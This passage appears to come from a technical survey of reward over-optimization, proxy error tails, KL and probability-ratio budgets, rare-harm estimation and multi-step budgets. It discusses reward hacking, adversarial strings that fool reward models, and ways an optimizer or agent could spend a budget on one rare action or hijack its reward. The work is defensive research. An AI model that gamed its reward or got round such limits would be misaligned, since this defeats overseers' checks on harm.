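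By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error X is light-tailed and independent of utility V under the base distribution, loosening the KL penalty raises true utility without limit, provided that utility has no upper limit. The exponential tilt multiplies an output's probability by e^((V+X)/λ), which is e^(V/λ) times e^(X/λ). Because V and X are independent, the tilt acts on each separately, and utility rises as much as it would at the same λ with a perfect proxy. The error's tail must fall faster than every exponential, since otherwise the tilted weights have no finite total once λ is small enough.

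Part of the KL budget still goes toward increasing the error instead of utility. Suppose utility and error are both normal, and the error has twice the standard deviation. A KL budget of 10 bits then raises utility by about 1.7 of its standard deviations, compared with 3.7 for a perfect proxy.

Kwa and colleagues found the same split for a quantilizer, a system that picks at random among all outputs above a score threshold. Raising the threshold lowers the quantilizer's fraction q. If the error is heavy-tailed and independent of utility, and utility has a sufficiently lighter tail, average utility eventually returns to the base's level as the threshold rises. This happens because when the sum of error and utility is very large, the error alone nearly always accounts for it, so a very high score is almost no evidence of high utility. If the error is independent and its tail falls faster than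 exponentially, average utility rises without limit.

They also simulated best-of-n with up to 65,536 draws. With normal error, true utility kept rising. With moderately heavy-tailed error, it usually peaked at around 100 to 1,000 draws and then declined. With extremely heavy-tailed error, it never rose noticeably.

In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) derive the limit of true utility under best-of-n as n grows, assuming that utility has a maximum and is independent of the error. With normal error, utility approaches the maximum. With exponential-type tails, it levels off between the base average and the maximum. With heavier tails, it returns to the base average, though this can be very slow. In their simulations with up to 512 draws, utility clearly declined with the heaviest tails but did not decline with one mildly heavy tail, although in theory it must eventually do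 so.

### Why light tails are not enough

Gao and colleagues found that true reward falls when optimization goes too far. That shouldn't happen if the reward models' errors are light-tailed and independent of utility. Kwa and colleagues think the errors most likely aren't independent, though they also allow that the errors in Gao and colleagues' reward models might have had heavier tails.

Dependence can do damage even with normal errors. Suppose half of all patches work and are worth 1, the rest are broken and worth 0, and an automated reviewer scores each patch at its worth plus a normal error. The error has a standard deviation of 1 for working patches and 2 for broken ones, perhaps because broken patches are more varied. A system that picks at random among patches above a threshold then does as follows:

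| Minimum score | Share of base patches that qualify | Share of those that work |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 50% |
| 1 | 40% | 62% |
| 2 | 16% | 50% |
| 3 | 4.5% | 25% |
| 4 | 1.2% | 5.6% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 0.5% |

Selection that helps in small amounts can be disastrous in larger amounts, even when no error has a heavy tail. Gui and colleagues prove that when errors are normally distributed, extreme selection leads to the level of utility where errors vary most. If that level is below average, best-of-n eventually does worse than a random draw as n grows.

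Kwa and colleagues give a similar counterexample, in which errors occur only when utility is within one standard deviation of its mean. They say average utility approaches zero, but the correct limit seems to be one standard deviation above the mean, because among outputs with errors, those with higher scores still tend to have higher utility. The example still supports their point, since average utility stops rising.

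*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) shows that some dependence between utility and error is harmless. If the two are jointly normal and utility varies more than the error, optimizing the proxy keeps raising utility whatever their correlation. In the jointly normal case, utility falls only if it already correlates negatively with the proxy under the base, which would be visible in ordinary data. The paper also constructs a heavy-tailed error that tends to be large when utility is low, and there optimization drives utility to its minimum. Surprisingly, utility falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) had distinguished optimization that becomes useless from optimization that becomes harmful, and proved that which one occurs depends on the error's tail. The later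 paper's example shows that the tail alone doesn't determine how fast utility falls.

### Tests on reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter model from OpenAssistant. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences generated by Llama 7B-chat.

One of their tools was the Hill estimator, which averages the logarithms of the ratios between the highest scores and a cutoff just below them. For a power-law tail of t^−a, the estimate settles near 1/a as the cutoff changes. On random tokens, Starling's estimate was about 0.20 for part of the range, which would mean a tail of t^−5, but it fluctuated elsewhere, and the other plots were also ambiguous. On Llama's text, the estimate never settled and the scores looked roughly normal. OpenAssistant's scores on random tokens also looked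 normal. The results on Llama's text matter more than those on random tokens, because nobody would use random tokens as a base distribution.

Sampling 16,000 outputs reveals little about anything rarer than one in 16,000, or about 14 bits. Kwa and colleagues therefore also searched for token sequences that Starling scores highly, using a method designed for finding jailbreaks. Their best find scored 2.24, and Llama would write it with a probability of about e^−1,340. If a model returned it 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama, the KL divergence would be about

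0.01 · (ln 0.01 + 1,339.70) = 0.01 · (−4.61 + 1,339.70) = 13.35 nats

The paper's total of 13.35 nats for the divergence is right, although its formula has a minus sign before 1,339.70 that would make the result negative. The gain in average reward is less certain. The paper reports 0.0257, but its formula, 0.01 · (2.2377 − 0.3329), gives 0.019. The reported figure would be correct if the base average were −0.3329. Either way, the gain is less than 0.002 per nat. For the same 13.35 nats, a quantilizer could draw from the top one in 630,000 of Llama's outputs.

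These tests found no sign of catastrophic Goodhart, but they measured the tail of the reward rather than the tail of the error. A light-tailed reward suggests a light-tailed error, although heavy tails in utility and error could in principle cancel out. The search also covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts, and it looked for high reward without weighing that reward against how improbable each text was.

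### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Later work mostly agrees that ordinary reward scores look light-tailed. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report this for common open reward models on ordinary prompts, so they had to create heavy tails by raising the reward to a power of 6, 8 or 10. With these rewards, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty, but typically rose and leveled off under Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10. They found a similar contrast when they trained a model to find token strings that exploit a reward model, and the KL-trained model's rewards had a heavier upper tail. However, they used the same penalty coefficient for every order, and Rényi divergence never falls as the order rises, so part of the benefit may come from a larger penalty.

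Optimization can also find outputs with scores far outside the normal range. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found gibberish that a top-ranked reward model scored at 34 to 44 on average, compared with 17 for good answers and −3 for random tokens. How much a policy with a limited KL budget can exploit such strings depends on how improbable they are under the base distribution.

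Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, report tails ranging from light to heavy across 500 prompts. They scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and call a tail heavy if many answers score close to the maximum. Heavy tails in this sense don't show that rare answers have enormous errors.

The evidence for dependence is stronger. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 answers per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations, all in code generation, the top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average. In one of these, a 7-billion-parameter Starling model chose less accurately as soon as it had more than one program to choose from, and by 32 programs its accuracy had dropped by 16.5 percentage points. A reward model can therefore look light-tailed in general and still give wrong answers higher scores in one domain.

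*CriticHack* (2026) found the same pattern in models that judge robots from images. In one study, a success outscored a failure about 81% of the time overall, but it outscored a run in which the robot handled the wrong object only 37% of the time. In one setting, wrong-object runs had the highest scores, and strong optimization reduced task success. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains why errors in ranking the best outputs matter so much. Under a KL penalty, the weight on an output grows exponentially with its score, so a proxy that misranks the best outputs eventually fails. A proxy that ranks the top tenth correctly can come close to the best possible result even if it misranks the rest.

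Models over-optimize rubric-based scores even though those scores are bounded. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a model trained with a weak grader reached its best result on an independent medical benchmark at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. A model trained with a stronger grader was still improving at the end. Under the stronger grader, the reference panel rejected between 15% and 28% of newly credited criteria, with no upward trend. But judges who didn't use the rubric still preferred the base model's answers, because the rubric left out things that mattered. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) likewise found that scores from a stronger grader rose and then fell while the training score kept improving. It points out that a constant grader bias would shift the curve without changing its shape.

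### What bounded rewards and caps still guarantee

The construction above fails if the proxy lies between 0 and 1, because no distribution can then have an enormous proxy score. With a KL penalty, pass-or-fail rewards such as unit tests give a stronger limit. However weak the penalty, the ideal optimizer moves no further from the base than the base restricted to passing outputs, so it makes no output more than 1/a times as likely as the base does, where a is the base's pass rate. Training without a penalty has no such limit, since it can settle on any passing output, however unlikely under the base.

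Bounding the reward loses information when large values are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent that would treat large and ruinous losses the same if developers clipped its rewards.

A bounded proxy also doesn't bound harm. If harm, rather than score, has the t^−3 tail in the table, the middle row describes a system that does 11 times the base's average harm at a KL divergence of 0.0004 bits. An optimizer would gain little from choosing that distribution under a bounded proxy, because moving one output in 100,000 can raise the average of a score between 0 and 1 by at most 0.00001. But the KL budget still allows it, and with this tail no KL budget above zero puts a finite limit on expected harm.

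If optimization makes no output more than k times as likely as it was under the base distribution, expected harm is still at most k times the base's average, however heavy the tail. A cap of 1,024 therefore limits expected harm to 1,536 units here. The actual worst case is about 15 units, the average over the most harmful 1/1,024 of base outputs, but calculating it requires knowing the whole tail. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* also notes that limiting the largest ratio still allows a gain in utility when errors are heavy-tailed.

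The guarantee requires the base's average harm to be finite and known. If the probability that harm exceeds t is t^−1.1 for t ≥ 1, the average is 11, and more than a quarter of it comes from the most harmful millionth of outputs, which a sample of 100,000 would probably miss. If that probability falls as slowly as 1/t, the average is infinite and a cap provides no guarantee.

### What would settle the question

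*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, lists the growth of reward errors under optimization among the field's most important open problems. To settle whether the tails are heavy, researchers would need to measure how the size of errors grows as they become less probable. Let L be the negative natural log of the probability that an error is at least a given size. That size grows like the square root of L for normal errors and in proportion to L for exponential ones. If it grows faster than L, the tail is heavy and a KL budget can fail catastrophically.

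As a practical test, Gui and colleagues suggest plotting the logarithm of the share of wrong answers that score above each level. The curve steepens for normal errors, becomes straight for exponential ones, and flattens for heavier tails. Researchers would also have to compare right answers with wrong ones at the top of the ranking, since the patch example fails even with normal errors. Both tests require answers that someone has checked without using the proxy.

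The sample also has to include answers as rare as those the optimizer can find. Gui and colleagues prove that if two proxies differ only in the top fraction δ of their rankings, their best-of-n results differ by at most nδ on a utility scale from 0 to 1. A defect confined to the top 1/100,000 would therefore barely affect best-of-32. But with best-of-100,000, the winner would come from that top fraction about 63% of the time. For a system with a 10-bit budget, researchers would need to sample many more than 1,024 answers per prompt.

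For very short outputs, researchers could measure the error on every possible output. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) scored every possible one-token answer to a question, up to about 256,000 of them. Combining these scores with each token's base probability and a trusted judgment of its quality would give the exact tail of the error. For longer outputs, researchers could search for the largest error per nat of improbability rather than the highest reward. Finding errors that grow faster than L would show that the danger is real, but failing to find them would not rule it out.

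## What budget leaves room for the task?

A budget has to be loose enough for the system to do its task and tight enough to keep harm rare. Whether any cap on the probability ratios does both depends on four numbers:

- the base harm rate, p
- the highest harm rate that developers will tolerate after optimization, h
- the base success rate, s, which is the probability that a draw from Q solves the task
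- the success rate that the optimized system has to reach, t

A cap k applies to successful outputs as well as harmful ones. The optimized system succeeds with probability at most ks, so it can reach t only if k is at least t/s. It does harm with probability at most kp, so a guarantee of h requires k to be at most h/p. Any workable cap therefore lies in the window

t/s ≤ k ≤ h/p

In the patch system, one draw in a thousand solves the task and one in a million is harmful. If the system has to succeed 90% of the time with at most 0.1% harm, the cap must lie between 0.9/0.001 = 900 and 0.001/0.000001 = 1,000. That is between 9.81 and 9.97 bits, so a 10-bit cap is slightly too loose.

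The lower end of the window assumes a perfect proxy. If a tenth of the working patches score too low for the system to select them, the lower end rises to 1,000 and the window shrinks to a single point.

The selection rule matters too. Best-of-n needs 2,302 draws to succeed 90% of the time, and with that many draws, harm could occur up to 0.23% of the time. Drawing 20,000 patches and picking at random from the top 20 succeeds about 91% of the time and keeps the cap at 1,000.

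### When no cap works

Suppose developers tolerate harm in only one output in 100,000. The upper end of the window falls to 10 while the lower end stays at 900, so no cap works. With a cap of 10, the system would solve the task at most 1% of the time. Each change below is just large enough to make the two ends meet:

| Change | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 10 |
| The base solves the task in 9% of draws | 10 | 10 |
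| The base does harm once in 90 million draws | 900 | 900 |
| An extra check rejects 98.9% of harmful patches and almost nothing else | 900 | 900 |
| The required success rate falls to 1% | 10 | 10 |

A stricter verifier helps only if it rejects harmful patches more often than working ones. Suppose it passes a fraction a of all patches, a fraction g of the harmful ones and a fraction w of the working ones. Among the patches that pass, the harm rate is pg/a and the success rate is sw/a, so the window becomes

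(t/s) · (a/w) ≤ k ≤ (h/p) · (a/g)

The factor a appears in both the lower and upper limits of the range of workable caps. Discarding useless patches therefore lets the system manage with a smaller cap, but it can't create a workable range if there wasn't one already.

Lowering the target reduces the harm per output but not the harm per solved task. Even with a perfect proxy, the worst case in the patch system is one harmful patch for every thousand working ones, at any cap up to 1,000.

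A more capable base model is often the best remedy. If the base already solved the task in half its attempts, any cap from 1.8 to 10 would leave room for the task and still meet the stricter limit on harm. This assumes that the more capable model isn't also more likely to do harm.

### The window under a KL budget

The same reasoning gives a window for a KL budget ε. Sorting outputs into successes and failures can't increase the divergence, so a success rate of t needs a divergence of at least kl(t‖s). Guaranteeing that harm stays below h requires a budget of at most kl(h‖p). The budget must therefore satisfy

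kl(t‖s) ≤ ε ≤ kl(h‖p)

For the patch system, with the original limit of 0.1% harm, the left side is 0.9 log₂ 900 + 0.1 log₂ (0.1/0.999) = 8.50 bits. The right side is 0.0085 bits, so the task needs a thousand times more divergence than the safety limit allows. The table also includes the order-2 Rényi divergence:

| Measure | Least budget for 90% success | Largest budget that keeps harm to 0.1% | Base harm rate at which a window opens |
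|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | 9.81 bits | 9.97 bits | one in 900,000 |
| Order 2 | 9.66 bits | 1.0 bits | one in 810 million |
| KL | 8.50 bits | 0.0085 bits | about one in 10^2,562 |

Testing could not establish the base harm rate in the last row. The KL window is empty because KL weights each outcome's log ratio by that outcome's probability under P, which is 90% for success but only 0.1% for the tolerated harm.

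The problem remains even when the task is easier. If the base distribution succeeds half the time, raising that to 90% takes only 0.53 bits of KL, but that budget still permits harm up to 3.8% of the time. For rare harms, a KL budget large enough for the task usually can't guarantee safety without further assumptions about the proxy.

### How many clean draws?

Setting the upper end of the window requires knowing p, the rate of harm in the base distribution. Reviewers can bound p by examining N independent draws from the base. The probability that they find no harm is (1 − p)^N, or about e^(−pN). This is 5% when pN is about 3, so if they find no harm in N draws, p is at most about 3/N with 95% confidence.

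A cap of 900 with a harm limit of 0.1% requires p to be at most 0.001/900, or about 1.1 in a million. Showing this takes about 2.7 million clean draws that have passed the verifier. If one raw proposal in ten passes, the developers need about 27 million proposals.

Even then, the test would probably fail. If the true harm rate is one in a million, a sample of 2.7 million draws has only a 7% chance of containing no harmful ones. Because that rate is so close to the limit, developers would need about 250 million draws, including about 250 harmful ones, for an even chance of showing that the rate is low enough. They therefore need the window to be wide, not just nonempty.

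Reviewers may also miss harmful outputs. If they catch only half, the required number of clean draws doubles. In the patch system, nobody can recognize a harmful patch by inspection, so reviewers would need some other test, such as running each patch in an isolated copy of the software and watching for damage.

In general, the number of clean draws needed is about 3k/h. Since k must be at least t/s, that is at least

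3t/(sh)

A base that succeeds half the time would therefore need about 5,400 clean draws for the same 0.1% limit, compared with 2.7 million for one that succeeds once in a thousand tries.

Developers could instead test the optimized system directly. Showing that its harm rate is below 0.1% takes only about 3,000 clean outputs. If each output is selected from 900 draws, the test also uses 2.7 million draws, but reviewers have to examine only 3,000 of them. But the result covers only that system under the test conditions, so developers have to repeat the test after every change, whereas a bound derived from the base distribution covers every system that respects the cap. Prinster and colleagues add that collecting data from an untested system may be unacceptable where mistakes are serious.

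### Estimating events too rare to sample

Several methods are meant to estimate small probabilities without millions of draws. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested four of them on language models with one, two and four layers. Each method had to estimate how often a particular token would be a model's top prediction on random inputs from a specified distribution, such as strings of Python code. Wu and Hilton measured the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion samples and chose tokens whose probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

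Two of the methods use *importance sampling*. They search for inputs that make the target token more likely, sample those inputs more often, and reweight the results to correct for the extra sampling. This is the same change of measure that bounds harm under P, applied to the inputs. One method adjusts each input token separately, and the other takes a random walk through whole inputs.

The other two methods extrapolate from the model's internal activations. The more sophisticated one splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts, treats the parts as independent, and combines each first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 samples into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones. The simpler method fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

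Wu and Hilton report squared errors in the logarithm of the probability. Converted into typical factors by which an estimate was too high or too low, their averages are:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 12.7 | 13.7 | 14.0 |
| Normal fit to the score gap | 11.1 | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| Recombined activations | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
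| Importance sampling, random walk | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

The best methods were typically wrong by a factor of 4 to 6. This understates the error developers would face, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which developers wouldn't have. An error of this size is far too large for a window between 900 and 1,000. It would be tolerable if the true harm rate were one in a billion, since the window would then run from 900 to a million.

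Importance sampling also has to find inputs that trigger the behavior. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is practically impossible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate if one treats the outputs as random. For this reason, Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation methods, even though these methods have larger errors.

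A failed search is especially dangerous when developers use the estimate to set a cap, because an estimate of p = 0, taken literally, would allow an infinite cap. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that searches over inputs often find no trigger for the rarest tokens and so return zero. Their method works on activations and breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It keeps the samples closest to producing the target token, generates new samples near them, and repeats. If a tenth of the samples survive each of nine rounds, the estimate is one in a billion.

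This method was less biased than recombining activations, and it was more accurate on the one-layer and four-layer models when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the older method could do better because it tends to overestimate. Underestimates do count much more when setting a cap, because an underestimate of p makes the safety guarantee false, while an overestimate makes the system less useful.

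All these experiments concern single tokens from small models, and the target token is known in advance. Wu and Hilton suggest that a more complex behavior could also count as an event, for instance when another model classifies some code as buggy. But the estimate would then miss any harm that the other model fails to detect.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) worked with full-sized models. A query that a model nearly always refuses may still occasionally produce a harmful answer, and they call the chance of this the query's *elicitation probability*. Most of the risk in a large deployment often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so they forecast how the highest probability grows with the number of queries.

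A query with elicitation probability p has a score of −ln(−ln p). Extreme-value theory, the study of the largest values in a sample, suggests that the highest score among n queries should rise linearly with ln n. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to larger numbers of queries. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of e^−20, or two in a billion, and the riskiest in 1,000 has e^−10, or one in 22,000. Each tenfold increase in queries halves the exponent, so the forecast probability for the riskiest query is 0.7% in 10,000 queries and 8% in 100,000.

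The researchers tested the forecasts on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a model wrote 100,000 queries. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 queries were used to forecast the highest probability among 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the misses were often large. A simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

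The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one answer in a whole deployment would contain the harmful text, which is closer to the number needed to set a budget. These forecasts, made from 1,000 test queries, were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 20.

In another test, the researchers used system prompts to give a model different jobs and personalities, then forecast how often it would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Errors in forecasting the highest elicitation probability were much smaller in this test, at 0.06 orders of magnitude, partly because such answers were much more common.

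These forecasts assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users adapt their queries to the model. Most of their misuse tests also measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. A developer can compute that probability directly from the model, but can't do the same for a harm that the specification fails to describe.

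### Setting the limit from a safe policy's data

Prinster and colleagues' method, *conformal policy control*, doesn't require a separate estimate of p. It starts with a policy Q whose harm rate is already acceptable and an untested, optimized policy P. Developers choose α, the highest average loss they will accept, and use data from Q to calculate how far to move toward P.

It controls the distance by clipping. For a clip β, the new policy gives each output a probability proportional to

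min{P(x), β · Q(x)}

Dividing by the total, Z, makes the probabilities add up to 1. As a result, the true cap on the ratio to Q is β/Z, which may be higher than β. For the toy patches from the first section:

| Clip β | Useless | Useful | Harmful | Largest ratio to Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 1 |
| 2 | 69% | 28% | 3.1% | 3.1 |
| 5 | 47% | 47% | 5.3% | 5.3 |
| 10 | 45% | 45% | 10% | 10 |

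The new policy ranges from the base at the lowest clip to P at the highest. A clip of 5 nearly halves the harm in P and slightly increases the share of useful patches. A system can sample from the new policy by drawing from P and accepting each draw with probability min{1, β · Q(x)/P(x)}. At β = 5, it accepts all useful and useless patches and half the harmful ones.

The method chooses the clip as follows:

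1. Draw outputs from the safe policy and record the loss from each, between 0 and a maximum B.
2. Start with a very small β and weight each recorded output by how much likelier it is under the clipped policy than under the policy that produced it.
3. Add one imaginary output with the largest weight likely to occur and the maximum loss B, then calculate the weighted average loss.
4. If the average is at most α, raise β and repeat. Otherwise, keep the last β that passed.

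The imaginary output stands in for the next real one, whose loss is not yet known. The search raises β and stops at the first failure because the estimated loss can fall again at higher values. Picking the most aggressive clip that looks safe would favor clips whose estimated risk happens to be too low.

Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss is then at most

α + max{α, B − α} · δ

where δ measures how much the chosen clip would change, on average and in relative terms, if one data point were replaced by another. The clipping itself supplies the smoothness that the proof needs, since raising β by 1% changes the probability of any output by at most about 1%.

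The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The safe policy's true expected loss is at most α.
- Losses have a known maximum.
- Any output that is possible under one of the policies is possible under all of them.
- Some clip passes the test.
- The weights are exact.

In practice, Prinster and colleagues approximate the weights by treating all earlier policies as one mixture and taking the largest weight in a sample. The guarantee also holds only on average over possible data sets and situations, so it doesn't ensure safety for any particular request. If the mix of requests changes, developers may have to calibrate again.

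### Three experiments with common harms

The first experiment tested a related method for choosing a threshold, not clipping. GPT-3.5 Turbo had answered nearly 5,000 medical questions, and GPT-4o had split the answers into separate claims. The method removed claims with confidence below a threshold, which was set to keep the share of false claims among the rest below a target. Over 25 random splits of the data and 20 targets from 0.5% to 10%, the average share of false claims stayed at or below the target. The method also kept at least as many true claims as two existing methods, and often many more.

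In the second experiment, a system chose which records to learn from in three data sets, on robot arms, airfoil noise and medical spending. It started with 48 records and added one in each of ten rounds, favoring records for which its predictions were uncertain. The researchers marked unusual records as likely to be infeasible and set a limit of 20% on infeasible choices. Clipping kept the rate of infeasible choices at the limit while prediction errors fell, in some cases to lower levels than without clipping.

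The third experiment imitated protein design. A language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols, and an artificial test function scored them and marked some as infeasible. The researchers trained the model for 20 rounds on its own results. Without clipping, more than 80% of its proposals were soon infeasible. Clipping controlled this rate. With limits somewhat above 60%, the model sometimes found slightly better sequences than it did without clipping, probably because it wasted fewer attempts.

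These results show that a limit on probability ratios can improve performance when failures waste effort. But the failures were common and easy to recognize, and the lowest limit in the two clipping experiments described here was 20%. The patch system has a limit of 0.1%, which demands much more of the method.

Suppose all n recorded patches are harmless and the clipped policy has a cap of 900. The weights average about 1, so the imaginary harmful patch adds 900/(n + 900) to the estimated harm rate. Keeping this below 0.001 takes about 900,000 clean draws, a third of the earlier figure, because the guarantee holds on average rather than with 95% confidence. But a sample that large has about a 59% chance of including at least one harmful patch. If that patch had a weight of 900, the estimate would roughly double and the clip would have to fall.

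The δ term is also a problem when harm is rare. With α at 0.001 and B at 1, an average change of 0.1% in the clip adds 0.001 to the bound, which doubles it. A single harmful patch in the data can change the clip by far more.

### Tuning n by average quality

Developers often choose n for best-of-n by finding where the true quality of the answers peaks. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) calls this peak the *hacking threshold*. Beyond it, more draws raise the proxy score and the divergence from the base distribution but lower the true quality.

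The paper that introduces the HedgeTune algorithm proves that for best-of-n with bounded, non-negative true quality, as n grows, average true quality either rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. There is at most one peak, so a search for the best n can't get stuck on a minor one. HedgeTune finds the peak from a sample of outputs with both proxy and true scores.

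For example, suppose an answer's true quality equals its percentile on the proxy, except that the top 1% of answers are worthless. The average quality of best-of-n is then

n/(n + 1) · 0.99^(n+1)

This is 0.49 for one draw, peaks at 0.81 for nine or ten draws, and falls to 0.36 for 100 draws, which is worse than not selecting.

Khalaf and colleagues also propose *Best-of-Poisson*, which draws one output plus a random number of others, Poisson-distributed with mean μ, and keeps the highest-scoring one. When the proxy scores are percentiles rather than raw scores, its KL divergence is within about 0.007 nats of that of the exponential tilt with the same average score, so it comes close to the best average score possible for its KL divergence. No output becomes more than μ + 1 times as likely as under the base, a cap equal to the average number of draws.

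Another approach corrects the score instead of limiting n. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses pessimism, which marks down options whose value is uncertain. On school mathematics problems, the accuracy of ordinary best-of-n rose and then fell as the number of draws grew, while that of the pessimistic method kept improving.

Neither approach replaces the limit from the window, because rare harms barely affect average quality. A developer who knows both limits should use the smaller of the hacking threshold and h/p.

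### Are worst-case budgets too strict?

A natural objection is that all these limits assume the worst case, an optimizer that selects for harm, while real systems are optimized for a high score. A developer who designs for the worst case may give up most of a system's usefulness to prevent harm that would never happen.

This objection is strong against the KL window. With a budget of 8.5 bits, just enough for the task, the worst-case harm is about 500 times the harm from an exponential tilt when harmful patches score the same as working ones. But a proxy that overrates harmful patches can remove most of that margin, as the earlier example of a tilted distribution showed.

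Under a cap, the worst case is much more plausible. A quantilizer with a cap of 900 makes every harmful patch that scores well enough for selection 900 times as likely. Harm therefore reaches its limit of 0.09% if harmful patches score as well as working ones, even without any attempt to cause harm. An incomplete specification makes this likely, because a patch that fixes the bug and opens a security hole can pass the same tests as one that only fixes the bug.

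Developers can loosen the cap if they have evidence that harmful outputs usually score badly. If only a fraction f of harmful outputs score high enough for selection, a quantilizer's harm rate is at most fkp, and the upper end of the window rises to h/(fp). Suppose testers write 300 harmful patches and none scores in the top thousandth of the base distribution. By the same rule as for clean draws, f is at most about 1% for patches of that kind, which would raise the upper end from 1,000 to 100,000. But testers can write only the kinds of harmful patch they think of, and developers need the budget to limit harm from the kinds testers miss.

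Conformal policy control makes a similar adjustment automatically when harm is common. It weights each harmful output in the data by its actual ratio, so it allows a looser clip if optimization makes harmful outputs less likely. When the data contain no harm, only the imaginary output is left, with worst-case weight and loss, so the worst case is hard to avoid for harms that are too rare to observe.

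## What happens over many steps and repeated decisions?

The budgets so far have covered a single output, such as one patch. An agent takes many actions in a row, and the result of each can influence the next. A *trajectory* is the record of all these actions and their results. Developers can set a budget for each action or for the whole trajectory, and the two protect against very different amounts of harm.

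### How divergence adds up

Everitt and colleagues write the probability of a trajectory as a product, with factors for the agent's actions and for the environment's responses. P and Q face the same environment, so its factors cancel in the ratio:

P(trajectory)/Q(trajectory) = Π P(aₜ | hₜ)/Q(aₜ | hₜ)

Here aₜ is the action at step t and hₜ is everything that happened before it. If every action's ratio is at most k, the ratio of a trajectory with T steps is at most k^T. In other words, caps multiply. Taking logarithms and averaging under P gives the *chain rule* for KL divergence:

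D_KL(P‖Q) = Σ E_P[D_KL(P(· | hₜ)‖Q(· | hₜ))]

The KL divergence of a trajectory is the sum of the divergences at each step, averaged over the histories that P produces. For a Rényi divergence of higher order, if the divergence at each step is at most ε after every possible history, then the divergence of a trajectory of T steps is at most Tε.

With a cap of one bit per step, a trajectory of 100 steps can become 2^100 times as likely as under the base distribution, or about 10^30 times. A cap of 10 bits on the whole trajectory, spread evenly over 100 steps, lets each step become only 2^0.1 times as likely, or about 1.07 times.

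### Which budget limits harm?

When harm depends on several actions together, only a cap on the whole trajectory limits it. Suppose a security hole opens only if an agent makes 20 particular choices, and the base makes each of them half the time. The base opens the hole in about one trajectory in a million. A cap of one bit per step lets the agent make every choice with certainty and so always open the hole, even though each choice is ordinary on its own. A cap of 10 bits on the whole trajectory limits the probability to about 0.1%.

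Everitt and colleagues suggest that a quantilizer may be less likely to hijack its own reward signal because doing so may take a very deliberate, and therefore rare, sequence of actions. A per-step budget can remove this protection because the total number of bits it allows grows with the length of the sequence.

A system can also use most or all of a whole-trajectory budget on a single action. Its first step could be an action that the base takes once in 1,024 trajectories, such as installing a script that does the rest of the work. It could then imitate the base for the other 99 steps without adding divergence. The teacher that learned to stay silent in Cohen and colleagues' experiment likewise used most of its budget in the first few turns. The cap still limits harm, but the base harm rate p has to include harm that follows the rare first action. Testers who examine only a few hundred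 base trajectories will probably never see that action.

Spreading the budget evenly prevents the switch, since a factor of 1.07 raises a probability of one in 1,024 only to one in 955. But it also prevents the system from using a single rare good idea. A more flexible rule multiplies the ratios step by step and keeps the running product within the cap. The system can then use its bits whenever they are most useful, and it regains some when it takes an action to which it gives a lower probability than the base does.

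A KL budget limits an average over trajectories, so a system can also concentrate its divergence in some of them. With a budget of 10 bits, it can use 100 bits in a tenth of its trajectories and copy the base distribution in the rest. In that tenth, it can do things the base would do once in 2^100 trajectories.

### Limits on each token during training

For a language model, each token is a step. *TROLL* (2025), a training method, sets a separate KL limit for each output token, measured from the previous version of the model. The theory behind such limits must also account for long sequences.

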